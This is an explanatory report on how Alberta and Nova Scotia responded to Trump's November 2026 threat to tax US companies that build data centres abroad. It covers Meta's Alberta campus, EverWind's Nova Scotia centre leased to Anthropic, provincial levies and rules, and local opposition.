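# How Canadian provinces responded to Trump's November 2026 threat to tax data centres built abroad

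## What Trump threatened, and why it concerned the provinces

On 20 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told a White House news conference that American companies could build data centres in other countries but would pay "a tremendous tax" if they did. A data centre is a building full of computer servers, and the newest and largest centres train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Several US companies had data centres planned or under way in Canada. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, was building in Alberta, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had signed a lease in Nova Scotia. On 24 November, Alberta's government said it would wait for details, and Nova Scotia's said it doubted that the tax would come.

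### What he said and what he left out

*Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) gives the fullest account of the remarks. Trump said that the United States was "not going to allow" its companies to put data centres in other countries, then added, "If they do that, they can," and threatened the tax in the next sentence. He called the idea "a breaking story" and said he had not yet mentioned it to his own people, adding, "But I'm telling them now."

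Taken literally, the first two sentences contradict each other. A ban would end a project, whereas a company could decide that cheap power or a quick permit abroad was worth paying a tax for, so a province could still hope to keep the investment. Trump did not clarify which he meant. According to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), an Associated Press story, he also promised "tremendous penalties on companies that try and do it", which could mean a tax, a fine or a tariff. Newspapers interpreted the threat differently. Semblen's *Trump Threatens Tax on Overseas Data Centers*, an automated comparison of the coverage, lists a New York Times headline in which Trump threatens to "bar" US firms from building abroad and a Washington Post headline in which he threatens "penalties". Canadian officials took him to mean a tax. Alberta's reply, in BNN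 Bloomberg's *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through on data centre tax* (2026), a Canadian Press story, referred to "potential taxes".

The only foreign project he singled out was in Finland, and he again spoke of a ban, saying that his administration would not allow it to proceed. The description fits Google's plan, announced in September, to invest at least €13 billion in Finland over 2027 and 2028, in data centres and supporting infrastructure at four locations (Google, 2026). Within a week of that announcement, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Google wanted to build in Finland because it found American permits too hard to get, that he was "not happy" about it, and that he wanted the company to change its thinking, as ServerNews reported in *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). The November threat therefore extended his complaint about Google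 to all US companies.

Finland is a poor test of whether that complaint had any effect, because if building there stays stopped, the cause may well be a Finnish regulatory order. *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that in October, soon after the complaint, the Finnish licensing authority ordered a Google subsidiary to suspend site preparation at two of the locations until the required environmental assessments were complete.

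Trump gave no rate, start date, legal basis or list of companies for the tax. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, noted that the US constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress or try to act alone. He also did not say what he would tax. "Tremendous" could describe a one-time levy on construction costs or a yearly levy on the income a foreign centre earns.

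It is also unclear which buildings would count. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests, based on Trump's talk of China, that he mainly had AI centres in mind. But AI centres are hard to separate from other data centres. Amazon's cloud business, for example, runs foreign data centres that hold many of the graphics chips used for AI and also do ordinary computing, and it built some of them before today's AI models existed. Those older sites would escape a tax on new construction but not one on owning or operating a centre abroad.

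### China, and the backlash at home

Trump cited the race with China as his reason. If data centres went to other countries, he said, "China will take all of them". He did not explain how. Deutscher connected the remark with reports that Chinese technology companies get around US limits on exporting advanced chips to China by training their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Four days before the news conference, the US Commerce Department had acted against this practice with new rules. As Semblen summarises them, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a US licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Canadian Press understood Trump more broadly, as warning that the United States could fall behind China if local opposition slowed construction at home.

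Canadian projects are an obvious target if the worry is that construction and jobs are leaving the United States, but an odd one if it is Chinese access to American chips. A data centre that Meta or Anthropic occupies gives Chinese firms no obvious way to get those chips, and the licensing rules already cover owners who might want to rent to Chinese firms. Trump said a good deal to indicate that his concern was construction and jobs. He told reporters, "We want them to build it here," and suggested that companies unable to build in Texas or California should go to West Virginia.

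Some of those companies were having trouble building at home. Opposition to data centres had grown through 2026, mostly over electricity bills, water and noise, even in places that usually welcome industry. In August, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had been enthusiastic about the industry, had ordered an audit of planned projects and wanted any that failed kept off the grid. Trump took the other side, writing on 31 August that communities that did not want data centres would end up "backwards and poor", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers* (2026). Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) pointed out that he was taking up an issue his party had been trying to avoid, nine weeks before the midterm elections.

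The Republicans lost control of Congress in the elections. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, counted 53 ballot measures on data centres in 13 states through November 2026, and voters chose to limit development in 52 of them, according to Bragg. Such measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, so the count probably overstates national hostility to data centres. An Associated Press survey is a better guide, and it still found that about three-quarters of voters in the election opposed a new data centre in their own community, according to Semblen. At the news conference, Trump urged communities to bargain with the companies instead of turning them away. *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026) quotes him as telling them, "Make the deal. They have plenty of money. Take it."

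A company that cannot get a site approved in Texas may look for one in Alberta. Riehl (2026), in *Trump doesn't want US data centres built in Canada*, read the threat as an attempt to stop US companies from seeking friendlier conditions elsewhere. This is a reporter's inference, but Trump's September post supports it, since he blamed American permits for Google's choice of Finland. Companies also build abroad for other reasons. Bragg's report includes a comment from a colleague, Ina Fried, that even companies with large American sites often need others abroad to keep services reliable, shorten the delay for distant users, and obey laws that require some data to stay in a particular country. A tax would raise the cost of those centres without giving the companies much reason to move them to West Virginia.

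### Why the provinces answer for data centres

A company that wants to build a data centre in Canada deals mainly with a province. The constitution gives provinces control of their public lands and natural resources, and since 1982 it has expressly let them make laws about the sites and facilities that generate electricity. Cities and towns, which decide on zoning, also get their powers from the province. Alberta has used this position to recruit data centres. Global News' *Alberta pitches cheap natural gas for data center boom* described a provincial government that courts them with cheap gas and, in doing so, somewhat undermines the country's clean power goals.

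The federal government in Ottawa regulates international trade and conducts relations with other countries. It also has some role in data centres, including a national framework for responsible development that a number of US companies have signed, but it matters here mainly because it represents Canada in Washington. Although a province can offer a US company land, gas and a fast approval, it cannot negotiate an exemption from an American tax. If the tax were imposed, the province would have to rely on Ottawa, or on the companies themselves, to argue the case.

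Ottawa was already in a difficult trade dispute with the Trump administration, and the provinces disagreed on how to handle it. In August 2026 Trump threatened new tariffs on Canada. *Experts warn Trump may be driving wedges between provinces with threatened tariffs* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) quoted experts who feared that the United States would exploit regional grievances to force concessions. Most provincial and territorial leaders supported Prime Minister Mark Carney's plan for counter-tariffs, but Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, wanted Ottawa to return to negotiations first (Global News, *Danielle Smith wants Ottawa to resume negotiations with U.S. before counter-tariffs*). The two national governments were still talking in November, when Carney met Trump to discuss trade on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in China, shortly before the news conference (Caruso-Moro, 2026, *Trump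 'not allowing' data centres outside U.S*). On the day of the data centre threat, the Washington Post revealed a secret memo in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, restricted defence ties with Canada, according to *Hegseth restricts defence ties with Canada* (Climenhaga, 2026), a post on an Alberta politics blog. None of the reports connects the data centre threat with the trade talks, and Trump's own example was Finnish, but Canadian governments still had to consider the threat alongside other American demands.

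### Megawatts, developers and tenants

An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in how much electricity it uses. It holds thousands of graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once. These turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, which the building must remove. Electricity is usually the hardest thing to secure, so companies state a centre's size as the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW), rather than as floor space. In July, Meta announced a one-gigawatt centre north of Edmonton, at a cost of $13 billion (Canadian dollars). Running at full power for a year, it would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours.

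A data centre's floor space can be a poor guide to its cost. The building planned for Anthropic at Point Tupper, on Cape Breton Island in Nova Scotia, would cover 18,600 square metres, and the project would cost $10 billion. That is more than half a million dollars per square metre, so most of the money must be going into equipment and power supply.

A data centre's developer and its tenant can be different companies. The developer finances and builds the centre, and often owns it afterwards. The tenant leases the space and uses the computing power. Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta that run data centres on the largest scale, often build their own but also rent. At Point Tupper, the energy company EverWind Fuels plans to finance, build and own the centre, and Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease. Trump threatened companies that "build" abroad, which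 on a strict reading would not include Anthropic in this case.

### From 20 to 25 November

- 20 November: Trump makes the threat at the White House, after returning from China, and says that he has not yet told his officials.
- 24 November: Alberta and Nova Scotia respond in emails to the Canadian Press. Alberta will wait to see whether details follow "in the coming weeks" and will keep working with Ottawa and its US partners. The office of Nova Scotia's premier, Tim Houston, says only Trump knows whether the threat is serious.
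- 25 November: Riehl reports that it is still not clear how serious the proposal was or how Trump would enforce it. Alberta repeats that it is waiting, and Jaxson Khan, a former federal policy adviser who now runs the company Aperture AI, expects the matter to "blow over" once the large technology companies have lobbied the administration.

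## Alberta: wait for details and keep working with Washington

In an email on 24 November, Ryan Fournier, press secretary to Premier Danielle Smith, said there were "no real details yet" and that the Alberta government would wait to see whether anything developed in the coming weeks. Meanwhile, it would keep working with Ottawa and its US partners "to make sure North America leads on AI, together", according to BNN Bloomberg. A spokesperson for Smith gave almost the same answer, including the closing phrase, to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The premier's office did not object to the tax, defend a particular project or offer the companies anything in either reply.

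### The case for a quiet answer

The government gave only one reason for waiting, the lack of details, and it is a good one. Alberta could not calculate the cost of a tax with no stated rate. It could have tried to lower costs for US companies, for instance by cutting its own levy on data centre equipment, but it would have been giving up revenue to offset a tax of unknown size that might never come. It also could not bargain for an exemption, because that is Ottawa's job.

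Other arguments for Alberta's reply are inference. Trump had already attacked Google's project in Finland by name, and a public quarrel with a Canadian premier might have led him to target Alberta's $13-billion project next. Restraint also fits Smith's preference for negotiation in the August tariff dispute.

The phrase about North America looks like a reply to Trump's argument about China. If the race is between China and North America, a data centre near Edmonton helps the American side, and taxing it would be self-defeating. Fournier did not mention China or make this argument explicitly, but "together" is most naturally read that way. The argument is weaker against Trump's other concern, the location of construction and jobs, because a centre built in Alberta employs workers there rather than in West Virginia.

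Waiting also had a drawback, because a company choosing a site that winter could not tell from Alberta's statement whether the province would help if the tax came. Riehl thought the threat could disrupt Alberta's plan to attract $100 billion in AI data centres. Only Washington could say what the tax was, so a firmer statement from Alberta would not have removed that risk, but it might have shown investors whether the province was prepared to share the cost.

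### How much of the boom is firm

To show what the provinces had at stake, the Canadian Press cited a York University report that found more than 200 data centres in planning across Canada, almost 80 per cent of them in Alberta. Lyndsey Rolheiser and Alexander Carlo, of York's Schulich School of Business, compiled it from a private dataset owned by Aterio, which collects information on large infrastructure projects. They used permits, utility filings and company disclosures to follow each centre from its first announcement to full operation. York University's *Researchers at York create first map of Canada's data centres* (2026) described the method in April, when the planned centres amounted to nearly ten times the existing ones and Alberta had more than 90 per cent of the planned capacity.

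The researchers published newer figures in July, which a columnist summarised in the Picton Gazette, a local Ontario newspaper. Canada had 194 operating centres with a combined capacity of 1.6 GW. Companies had proposed or were already building another 213, with a capacity of 22.2 GW. Alberta had almost 80 per cent of these planned sites but 92 per cent of the planned capacity, because the centres planned there are larger than those planned elsewhere. That works out to roughly 170 sites and 20 GW.

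Alberta is very unlikely to get 20 GW of data centres soon. The province's record electricity demand is about 12.8 GW, according to the Government of Alberta's page *By the numbers*. By the end of July, data centre developers had asked the Alberta Electric System Operator, which runs the grid, to connect about 19.6 GW of new demand. The operator had set an interim limit of 1.2 GW for large new connections, about 6 per cent of what the developers wanted, and had already allocated all of it. Developers can get around the limit by burning gas on site for power, but then they need a power plant as well as a data centre.

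A project enters the York count when a company announces it, so the count includes plans with no power, no tenant and perhaps no money. The province also receives proposals like these. Six days before Trump's news conference, Potkins (2026) reported in *Alberta is bringing in rules to block frivolous data-centre proposals* that Nate Glubish, Alberta's technology minister, had said new legislation would discourage proposals that "do not have substance". If some of the 170 projects disappear over the next year, it will be hard to tell whether the threat of a US tax contributed.

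The same caution applies to the province's other measures of interest. More than 70 companies are using Alberta's "concierge service", a team that helps developers get regulatory approvals. This is a sign of demand, but asking for help with permits commits a company to very little. The $100 billion is a five-year goal for private investment, and investors have not yet promised the full amount.

The York figures are more useful for showing who owns the projects. More than 85 per cent of the large planned centres with an identified owner were American-owned. The researchers could not identify an owner for about a third of the new projects, so the true share could be much lower or somewhat higher. Even so, Alberta has little chance of reaching $100 billion without US companies, and losing only the serious US companies would hurt it far more than losing a hundred speculative proposals.

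### Meta's campus in Sturgeon County

The most serious of them is Meta, which announced a campus on 8 July 2026 in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton, in an industrial zone called Alberta's Industrial Heartland. It would be Meta's 33rd data centre and its first in Canada. The site covers 1,750 acres, or about seven square kilometres, with 2.9 million square feet of floor space. Meta's $13 billion does not include the AI chips or the power plant, so the full investment will be considerably larger.

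Reports usually call it a one-gigawatt centre, but *By the numbers* gives several power figures that are easy to confuse.

| Power | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 970 MW | Demand that the grid operator has approved for the first phase |
| 932 MW | Maximum output of the Greenlight Electricity Centre, a new gas-fired power plant |
| 250 MW | Supply that Meta has agreed to buy from the power company Capital Power for more than ten years |
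| 1,800 MW | What the finished campus would draw, from the grid and from generators on site |

The "one gigawatt" figure is therefore close to what the first phase needs, and the finished campus would need almost twice as much. The first phase takes about four-fifths of the 1.2 GW that the grid operator had available to allocate, so any later project on this scale will have trouble getting the same terms.

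Greenlight is itself a $4.6-billion project, owned by the Canadian pipeline company Pembina, the power developer Kineticor, and an infrastructure fund run by the US bank Morgan Stanley. The owners made their final decision to invest on 2 July, six days before Meta's announcement. The plant will burn about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which matters to a province that produces around 60 per cent of Canada's natural gas. If a US tax led Meta to scale back, that would also affect the plant's owners and Alberta's gas producers.

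The project moved quickly in 2026. When Patrick Lennox, a writer for the magazine Alberta Views, visited the area in early spring, he found open fields that two US firms had recently bought for AI data centres. *AI Data Centres Invade Alberta* (Lennox, 2026) reports that the provincial government approved Meta's project in June. Meta was already building when Trump made his threat. The company expects more than 3,000 construction jobs at the peak and 300 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $43 million it spends on the centre. Most of the jobs would therefore come in the next few years, when a tax or a delay would do the most damage.

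After that, the benefit to Alberta is mainly money. The government expects the project to bring Albertans about $250 million a year in royalties, taxes, levies and transmission fees. About $197 million of this is transmission fees, which Meta would pay to use the high-voltage grid, as any large industrial customer does. These fees are not government revenue, but they spread the cost of the grid over more users. The government estimates that they could lower the transmission part of household bills by up to 6 per cent. Sturgeon County's mayor expects more than $40 million a year in property taxes, and the project comes with a commitment of about $60 million for local roads and water systems.

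Alberta had put little public money at risk. In an August 2026 news release, *Leading AI Development Responsibly*, the Government of Alberta promised that Albertans would not pay for data centres and would share in the profits, and that it would put the grid first and tightly control water use. Since 2025, provincial law has required data centres to pay for the transmission upgrades they need. The government's web page *Alberta's AI data centres* goes further and says that Meta paid all of the costs and carries all of the risk.

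If that is right, a US tax that stopped the project would cost Alberta future income, not money it had already spent. But the claim about risk goes too far. Alberta has committed most of its scarce grid allocation to one customer, Meta. If Meta pulled out halfway, other developers would have lost time waiting for power they could have used.

The same page differs in emphasis from Fournier's email. It calls Meta's campus a roadmap for Canadian companies and says the "bigger prize" will come when they build their own centres and keep the full value at home. The government could consistently want American investment now and Canadian ownership later, but it was telling Washington that North America should lead together while telling Albertans that the American project was a first step towards something better.

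### New rules for the next projects

Alberta was changing its own rules for data centres when Trump made his threat. *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill* (MacPherson, 2026) reports that the government introduced Bill 42 that same week, a broad bill that moves authority over data centre approvals from municipalities to the province. Municipal councils had been able to stop projects, as Rocky View County's council did in September 2025 when it refused the planning changes that a proposed 1,100-acre campus needed. The bill would make it harder for councils to block projects this way.

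Friesen (2026) reported in *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go* that the government also proposed keeping data centres at least 600 metres from homes and limiting their use of farmland, to answer residents' concerns. MacPherson found that the bill left out almost all of the specific protections provincial leaders had promised. Residents would have to trust the government to add them later, although the bill already included the shift of power to the province.

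The new limits are unlikely to affect Meta much. The Government of Alberta's *AI data centres in Alberta* proposes treating any centre already under construction when the rules take effect as approved. A project at an earlier stage would be exempt from the distance and farmland rules if it had a municipal development permit, a signed agreement for transmission service, or an application before the provincial utilities regulator. Regulations would set the exact milestones. A US company that had only bought land would have to consider both these rules and the possible American tax, which was less definite.

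The bill also shows that the government was under pressure at home. Glubish had spent the autumn at town halls on data centres, and critics such as Lennox accused the government of giving up farmland to foreign technology companies. Loudly defending Meta against Trump would have supported their case. This may be another reason the government's reply was short, though this too is inference.

### Alberta's own tax on data centres

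Alberta already has its own tax on data centres. Under Part 9.1 of its Corporate Tax Act, a centre of 75 MW or more pays a yearly levy of up to 2 per cent on the value of its computing equipment. Most existing centres fall below that threshold, since Canada's operating centres average about 11 MW in the York figures. Planned centres average 122 MW, so a typical new project would pay.

Companies can deduct the whole levy from the corporate income tax they owe Alberta. At the full rate, a centre with $10 billion of equipment owes a levy of $200 million. If the company owes $300 million in Alberta income tax that year, it pays the levy plus the remaining $100 million, the same total as without the levy. If it owes only $50 million in income tax, it still pays the $200 million levy. The levy therefore works as a minimum tax and costs a company extra only when its Alberta income tax is less than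 the levy.

Glubish defended the levy in the legislature on 30 November, ten days after Trump's threat. He said it stops foreign companies from avoiding Alberta tax by moving their profits offshore, according to Palliser Post's *Alberta minister defends data centre levy as opposition raises cost concerns* (2026). The design fits that purpose because a multinational can often shift its profits to another country, but it cannot do the same with a data centre in Sturgeon County. Opposition member Peter Guthrie pressed Glubish on energy costs, jobs and political access.

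Companies can object that the levy is due whether or not a centre makes money. A new centre that has spent heavily on chips may have little taxable profit for years, so the deduction is worth least to it at the start. The government says it allowed the deduction to limit the effect on Alberta's competitiveness, which implies that a tax on equipment can drive investment away. Meta still announced its campus after the levy had appeared in the 2026 budget.

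The levy is in force, but it is hard to say what Alberta will collect from Meta's campus, which is still under construction. Most of the equipment to be taxed has yet to arrive. Without transmission fees, the government's estimate of $250 million a year leaves about $53 million for royalties, other taxes and the levy combined. At the full rate, the levy alone would raise that much from $2.7 billion of equipment, and a campus whose buildings cost $13 billion will surely hold more. The government may have assumed a lower rate, counted only what the levy adds after the deduction, or described an early year. If it described an early year, Alberta stands to lose more from a cancelled or smaller campus than the estimate suggests.

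The levy also made it awkward for Smith to protest publicly, because Trump could have replied that she was taxing data centres in Alberta too. Most of the companies that will pay the levy are American. In 2025, Ottawa had dropped its digital services tax, a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, under pressure from Washington. Alberta's levy is easier to defend than that tax because it applies to any owner and only to machines in the province.

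## Nova Scotia: doubt that the tax will come

Nova Scotia's government replied on the same day as Alberta's and was more willing to guess. *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Premier Tim Houston's office wrote in an email on 24 November that only Trump knew whether his threat was serious. The office added that he had made similar threats before. Global News (2026) reported that the office gave the example of his 2025 call for a 100 per cent tariff on foreign films, which never took effect.

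Saying that only Trump knows leaves open whether the tax will come. But there is little reason to mention the film tariff, which never came, except to suggest that this tax may not come either.

### The case for doubt

Alberta declined to judge the threat without details, but Houston's office relied on Trump's record, which was some of the best evidence available in November.

The film tariff closely resembles the data centre tax. In both cases, Trump wanted American companies to bring home work they did abroad, and Canada hosted a good deal of it. Ontario alone had productions for Netflix, Amazon and Warner Bros. But Trump had taken the film tariff further. He announced on Truth Social in May 2025 that he was starting the process of imposing it, according to Global News' *Ford government will ‘wait and see’ if Trump follows through* (2025), whereas he threatened the data centre tax before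 telling his own officials. If the more developed plan was never carried out, the vaguer one should be less likely to take effect.

Khan, the former federal adviser, told Riehl he would be surprised if the remark had any major effect. He cited lobbying by the technology companies and Trump's loss of Congress in the midterms. Neither reason depends on the film comparison, so doubt about the tax does not rest only on a provincial government's hopes for its own project.

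Still, a single example chosen by the office is weak evidence. Trump did impose other tariffs he had threatened, including on Canadian steel and aluminium, and someone arguing the opposite case could have cited those. A threat can also do damage without becoming law, because a lender who gives the tax even a one-in-ten chance may charge more for a loan or delay making it.

The two governments would need different news to change their minds. Alberta was waiting for details, so a rate and a start date would oblige it to respond. Those details should matter less to Nova Scotia, because the film tariff had a rate from the start and never took effect. A signed order or a bill in Congress would be better evidence that the tax is coming. Until then, both positions lead to the same behaviour. Ontario's government said in 2025 that it would "wait and see" about the film tariff, much as Alberta did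 about data centres.

Dismissing the threat was more convenient for Nova Scotia than waiting to see whether the tax would come. The first phase at Point Tupper is due to open in late 2027, about a year after the threat, so EverWind has to raise money and order equipment soon, whatever Washington does. If Houston had taken the tax seriously, he would have given lenders a reason to hold back. He was also defending the project against critics in the province, who would have welcomed another argument against it. These considerations may not have influenced the email.

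### EverWind's campus and Anthropic's lease

Halifax-based EverWind Fuels was already pursuing a large wind and hydrogen development in Nova Scotia when it announced the data centre on 16 October. It described its tenant only as a "leading frontier AI developer", according to The Canadian Press' *EverWind says $10B AI data centre proposal largest private investment* (2026). Anthropic identified itself as the tenant later that day.

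EverWind will own the centre, on its existing industrial site at Point Tupper, and Anthropic will lease space and power there. *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind's $10B Nova Scotia data centre* (McIntyre, 2026) notes that Anthropic typically buys computing power from large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Those companies supply the machines and deal with landlords, power suppliers and local governments. But at Point Tupper, Anthropic deals directly with the owner, and residents know whose models the centre will run.

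EverWind would spend a little over $8 billion of the $10 billion on the data centre campus and $2 billion on onshore wind farms. The campus would open in late 2027, drawing 95 MW, and a 325 MW expansion in mid-2028 would bring the total to 420 MW, according to The Canadian Press' *Houston resists calls for legislation as AI data centre backlash grows* (2026).

The first phase is much more certain than the expansion. McIntyre identifies Anthropic as the tenant for the first phase and describes the expansion as potential. The $8 billion probably covers both, however. Over 420 MW, it comes to about $19 million per megawatt, somewhat more than the roughly $13 million that Meta plans to spend in Alberta, excluding chips. Over the first phase's 95 MW alone, it would be $84 million per megawatt, which is plausible only if the sum includes the AI chips, and tenants who lease space and power usually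 supply their own. If only the first phase went ahead, the investment would therefore probably fall well short of $10 billion, whether or not the US imposed the tax.

EverWind expects the project to create 2,000 construction jobs and 215 permanent ones. That is one permanent job for about every $47 million, close to the ratio at Meta's campus, where most of the jobs would also come during construction. Nova Scotia depends more heavily on a single company's decision than Alberta, which had many other planned centres, however doubtful. EverWind calls Point Tupper the largest private investment in Nova Scotia's history, and Anthropic is the only tenant it has announced.

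Anthropic has larger plans for Canada. McIntyre reports that it was hiring Canadian staff to find and lease sites and secure electricity, and that one job posting referred to bringing "gigawatts of compute online in Canada". One gigawatt would be more than ten times the capacity of the first phase at Point Tupper. Anthropic therefore has more at stake in a US tax than this one lease, and has good reason of its own to argue against the tax in Washington.

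### Electricity and water

At full power, the first phase would use about 830 million kilowatt-hours a year, the same as 83,000 homes using 10,000 kilowatt-hours each. The full campus would use about 3.7 billion, the same as 368,000 such homes. Nova Scotia has only about a million people, so a centre of that size could affect everyone's electricity bill.

The centre needs new lines and equipment, and if the power company recovers that expense from all its customers, households pay some of it. EverWind has committed to paying for all the network upgrades associated with the project, according to *Anthropic signs lease for $10-billion Nova Scotia data centre* (Riehl, 2026). If the power company also has to run more expensive plants to serve the centre, the average price of electricity rises for everyone unless the centre pays a rate that covers the difference. EverWind has said in general terms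 that it will protect customers from price increases, but its commitment to pay for upgrades does not determine what it will pay for power.

The wind farms should help by adding supply to meet the data centre's demand, but the timing is difficult. In July the province gave environmental approval to Ocean Lake, a 158-turbine wind farm that EverWind is developing in Guysborough County with the development company of the Membertou First Nation. Construction should start in 2029 and finish five years later, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia approves plans for the province’s largest onshore wind farm* (2026). Other farms in EverWind's portfolio may be ready sooner, but Ocean Lake could not supply the data centre until several years after the centre opens. Even then, the grid would have to cover calm periods, because an AI data centre runs day and night.

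The July approval covers the wind farm and not the data centre. In November, the data centre was still a plan that depended on grid upgrades.

Cooling water would come from Landrie Lake, which also supplies the nearby town of Port Hawkesbury, according to Haligonia's *What we’ve read about the $10B AI data centre* (2026), a roundup of local coverage. EverWind has committed to a closed-loop system, in which the same water circulates through sealed pipes, carrying heat from the machines to the outside. This generally uses much less water than cooling towers, which evaporate it. It still uses some, because the operator has to fill the loop and top it up, and some closed-loop designs also evaporate water to release the heat. To judge the commitment, residents would need to know how much water the centre will take from the lake each day.

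### How Houston changed his position

On 18 June, five months before the email, Houston told reporters that his government was not actively pursuing data centres, that there was no active proposal and that the matter was not a top priority (Armstrong, 2026, *N.S. premier says future support for data centres depends on energy supply*). He was willing to discuss them once the province's major energy projects, including Wind West, an ambitious plan for offshore wind farms, were fully operational. He also ruled out committing to a data centre unless the province could fully supply its energy "without any risk to Nova Scotians".

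In June, Houston wanted the wind farms built before the data centres. On 23 September he reversed the order, saying that data centres should help create demand and an investment case for energy projects (The Canadian Press, *Premier Tim Houston softens stance on data centres operating in Nova Scotia*, 2026). There is a sound argument for this, since a wind developer has to show lenders that someone will buy the power, and a data centre with a 20-year tenant is a very good customer. Building the wind farms first is safer for households but harder to finance.

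Houston said companies would have to protect water and electricity customers, strengthen communities, create economic opportunity and keep critical Canadian data in Canada. He said those that could not meet this standard "will not build here in Nova Scotia".

The premier defended his change of stance on data centre proposals on 15 October, the day before EverWind's announcement. In The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia premier defends changing his stance on welcoming data centre proposals* (2026), he attributed the change to world events, new federal rules and Ottawa's position on data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data and computing on its soil. He said the point of his June statement had been that households should not pay more so that an industrial user could have power, and "that sentiment remains".

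This is only part of what he said in June. He had also wanted the energy projects finished first, but he dropped that condition. The federal framework doesn't give Nova Scotians much protection either. EverWind and Anthropic have both signed it, but Riehl describes it as voluntary and non-enforceable. Houston had also said that Canada could not rely on other countries to store its data. That argument fits the project awkwardly, because the tenant is an American company that intends to serve customers around the world from Point Tupper. Two months after he made it, the project, his province's largest private investment, faced a possible US tax.

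EverWind's proposal may have influenced Houston as much as anything Ottawa did. By 26 September, three days after his statement, CBC News was interviewing local leaders in Richmond County about the plan. On 16 October Houston sat in the front row as EverWind announced it. In June, just under four months earlier, he had called the discussion "so far out in the future".

### The dispute at home

Much of the criticism was about how quickly and quietly the project had come together. Julissa Stewart, who lives about 20 minutes from the site, told the Canadian Press that she was not against economic development but had serious concerns about "how this is being rolled out". She said the speed of the plan and the lack of consultation had shocked her.

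EverWind's chief financial officer said on 27 October that a strict non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic had prevented the company from consulting residents before the announcement. Companies often keep site searches secret so that competitors do not learn of them and landowners do not raise their prices. But by the time residents heard of this project, Anthropic had signed a 20-year lease. Residents could still try to influence the conditions, but it was late to argue about whether EverWind should build the centre.

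The New Democratic Party (NDP), one of the two opposition parties, wanted a law to protect electricity customers. Its leader, Claudia Chender, asked how the government would enforce the companies' assurances, which by then included promises to pay for grid upgrades and fund community priorities. Both opposition parties called for an emergency sitting of the legislature to debate the project, according to Global News' *‘Just not acceptable’* (2026).

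Houston resisted the calls for legislation. His answer on electricity prices was still the one he had given on 15 October: "We're not going to drive up the rates." He had said that a company that failed to meet his standard would not build, so he could argue that the government already had enough control. That control would weaken once EverWind had spent billions of dollars and the centre employed people in Cape Breton, because it would then be much harder to stop the project over a broken promise. A law would still apply, and a later premier could not quietly ignore it. Alberta already had a law making data centres pay for transmission upgrades, while Nova Scotia was relying on a promise from EverWind.

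Members of the legislature questioned EverWind's chief financial officer in public on 27 October, at a hearing of the committee on natural resources and economic development. Chender and the Liberal leader, Iain Rankin, attended. Creamer (2026), in *Five takeaways from the EverWind data centre committee meeting*, wrote that EverWind answered some questions and dodged others. The committee has no power to set electricity rates, though its hearings can bring out information.

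Houston's office also sent a complaint to Sibo Chen, a professor of communication at Toronto Metropolitan University who had commented critically on the project, and the premier stood by the complaint, according to The Canadian Press' *N.S. premier doubles down on complaint to professor* (2026). This was an unusual step for a premier's office and suggests that the government was worried about losing the argument in Nova Scotia.

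It is hard to say how widespread the opposition was. More than 100 people, a modest crowd, marched to the legislature in Halifax on 17 October, but organisers then planned rallies for 7 November in several communities, including Port Hawkesbury. Some of the resistance predated EverWind's plan. In June, the council of Cumberland County, on the mainland, had voted to start work on a moratorium on data centre construction while it developed rules. In Richmond County, Warden Lois Landry, who heads the council, welcomed the economic opportunity but said it was "not a blank cheque".

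### EverWind's record and its deadline

EverWind was also in a dispute with Newfoundland and Labrador. The province's government confirmed on 20 October that it was still trying to collect fees for public land it had set aside for the company's wind and hydrogen project on the Burin Peninsula. Matthew Tinari, EverWind's chief financial and strategy officer, denied that the company owed anything. He said it had never signed a reservation agreement or accepted the proposed fees (Smellie, 2026, *Firm behind planned Anthropic data centre in Nova Scotia denies owing fees*).

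The disagreement over fees has little bearing on whether EverWind can build a data centre. The Burin project, which Smellie describes as failed, is more relevant because it shows that a large EverWind plan can collapse even without a tax threat from Trump. But Point Tupper has a signed tenant, which should make it easier to finance than a project still looking for customers.

EverWind also has a tight deadline. It gave itself about 14 months from the announcement to the opening of the first phase, and at the end of October it had not yet held its first information sessions for residents. A delay in financing or in the grid upgrades could push the opening into 2028, even if Trump drops the threat.

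## Other provinces, Ottawa and the case for relying less on US companies

National coverage of the threat centred on Alberta and Nova Scotia. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's Canadian Press story of 24 November refers to "provinces" in general, but the story is based on replies from those two governments. Ontario, Quebec and the federal government do not appear to have commented publicly on the threat by early December. There is less evidence about British Columbia, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, New Brunswick, and Newfoundland and Labrador. None of them features prominently in the national reports, but one may have answered a local reporter.

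Ottawa's silence matters more than any province's because only the federal government can negotiate with Washington. Alberta said it would keep working with Ottawa, but its statement does not show what Ottawa intended to do. Federal officials may have raised the tax privately with the Americans, or they may have decided that a remark without details needed no answer. Carney met Trump before the threat, so their meeting does not show how Ottawa responded to it.

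### How the other provinces treated data centres

BetaKit's *Here’s how every Canadian province and territory is governing data centres*, a guide from early September, describes policies that ranged from recruiting data centres to refusing them. These policies predate Trump's threat, so they show what each province wanted from developers but not what it thought of the proposed tax.

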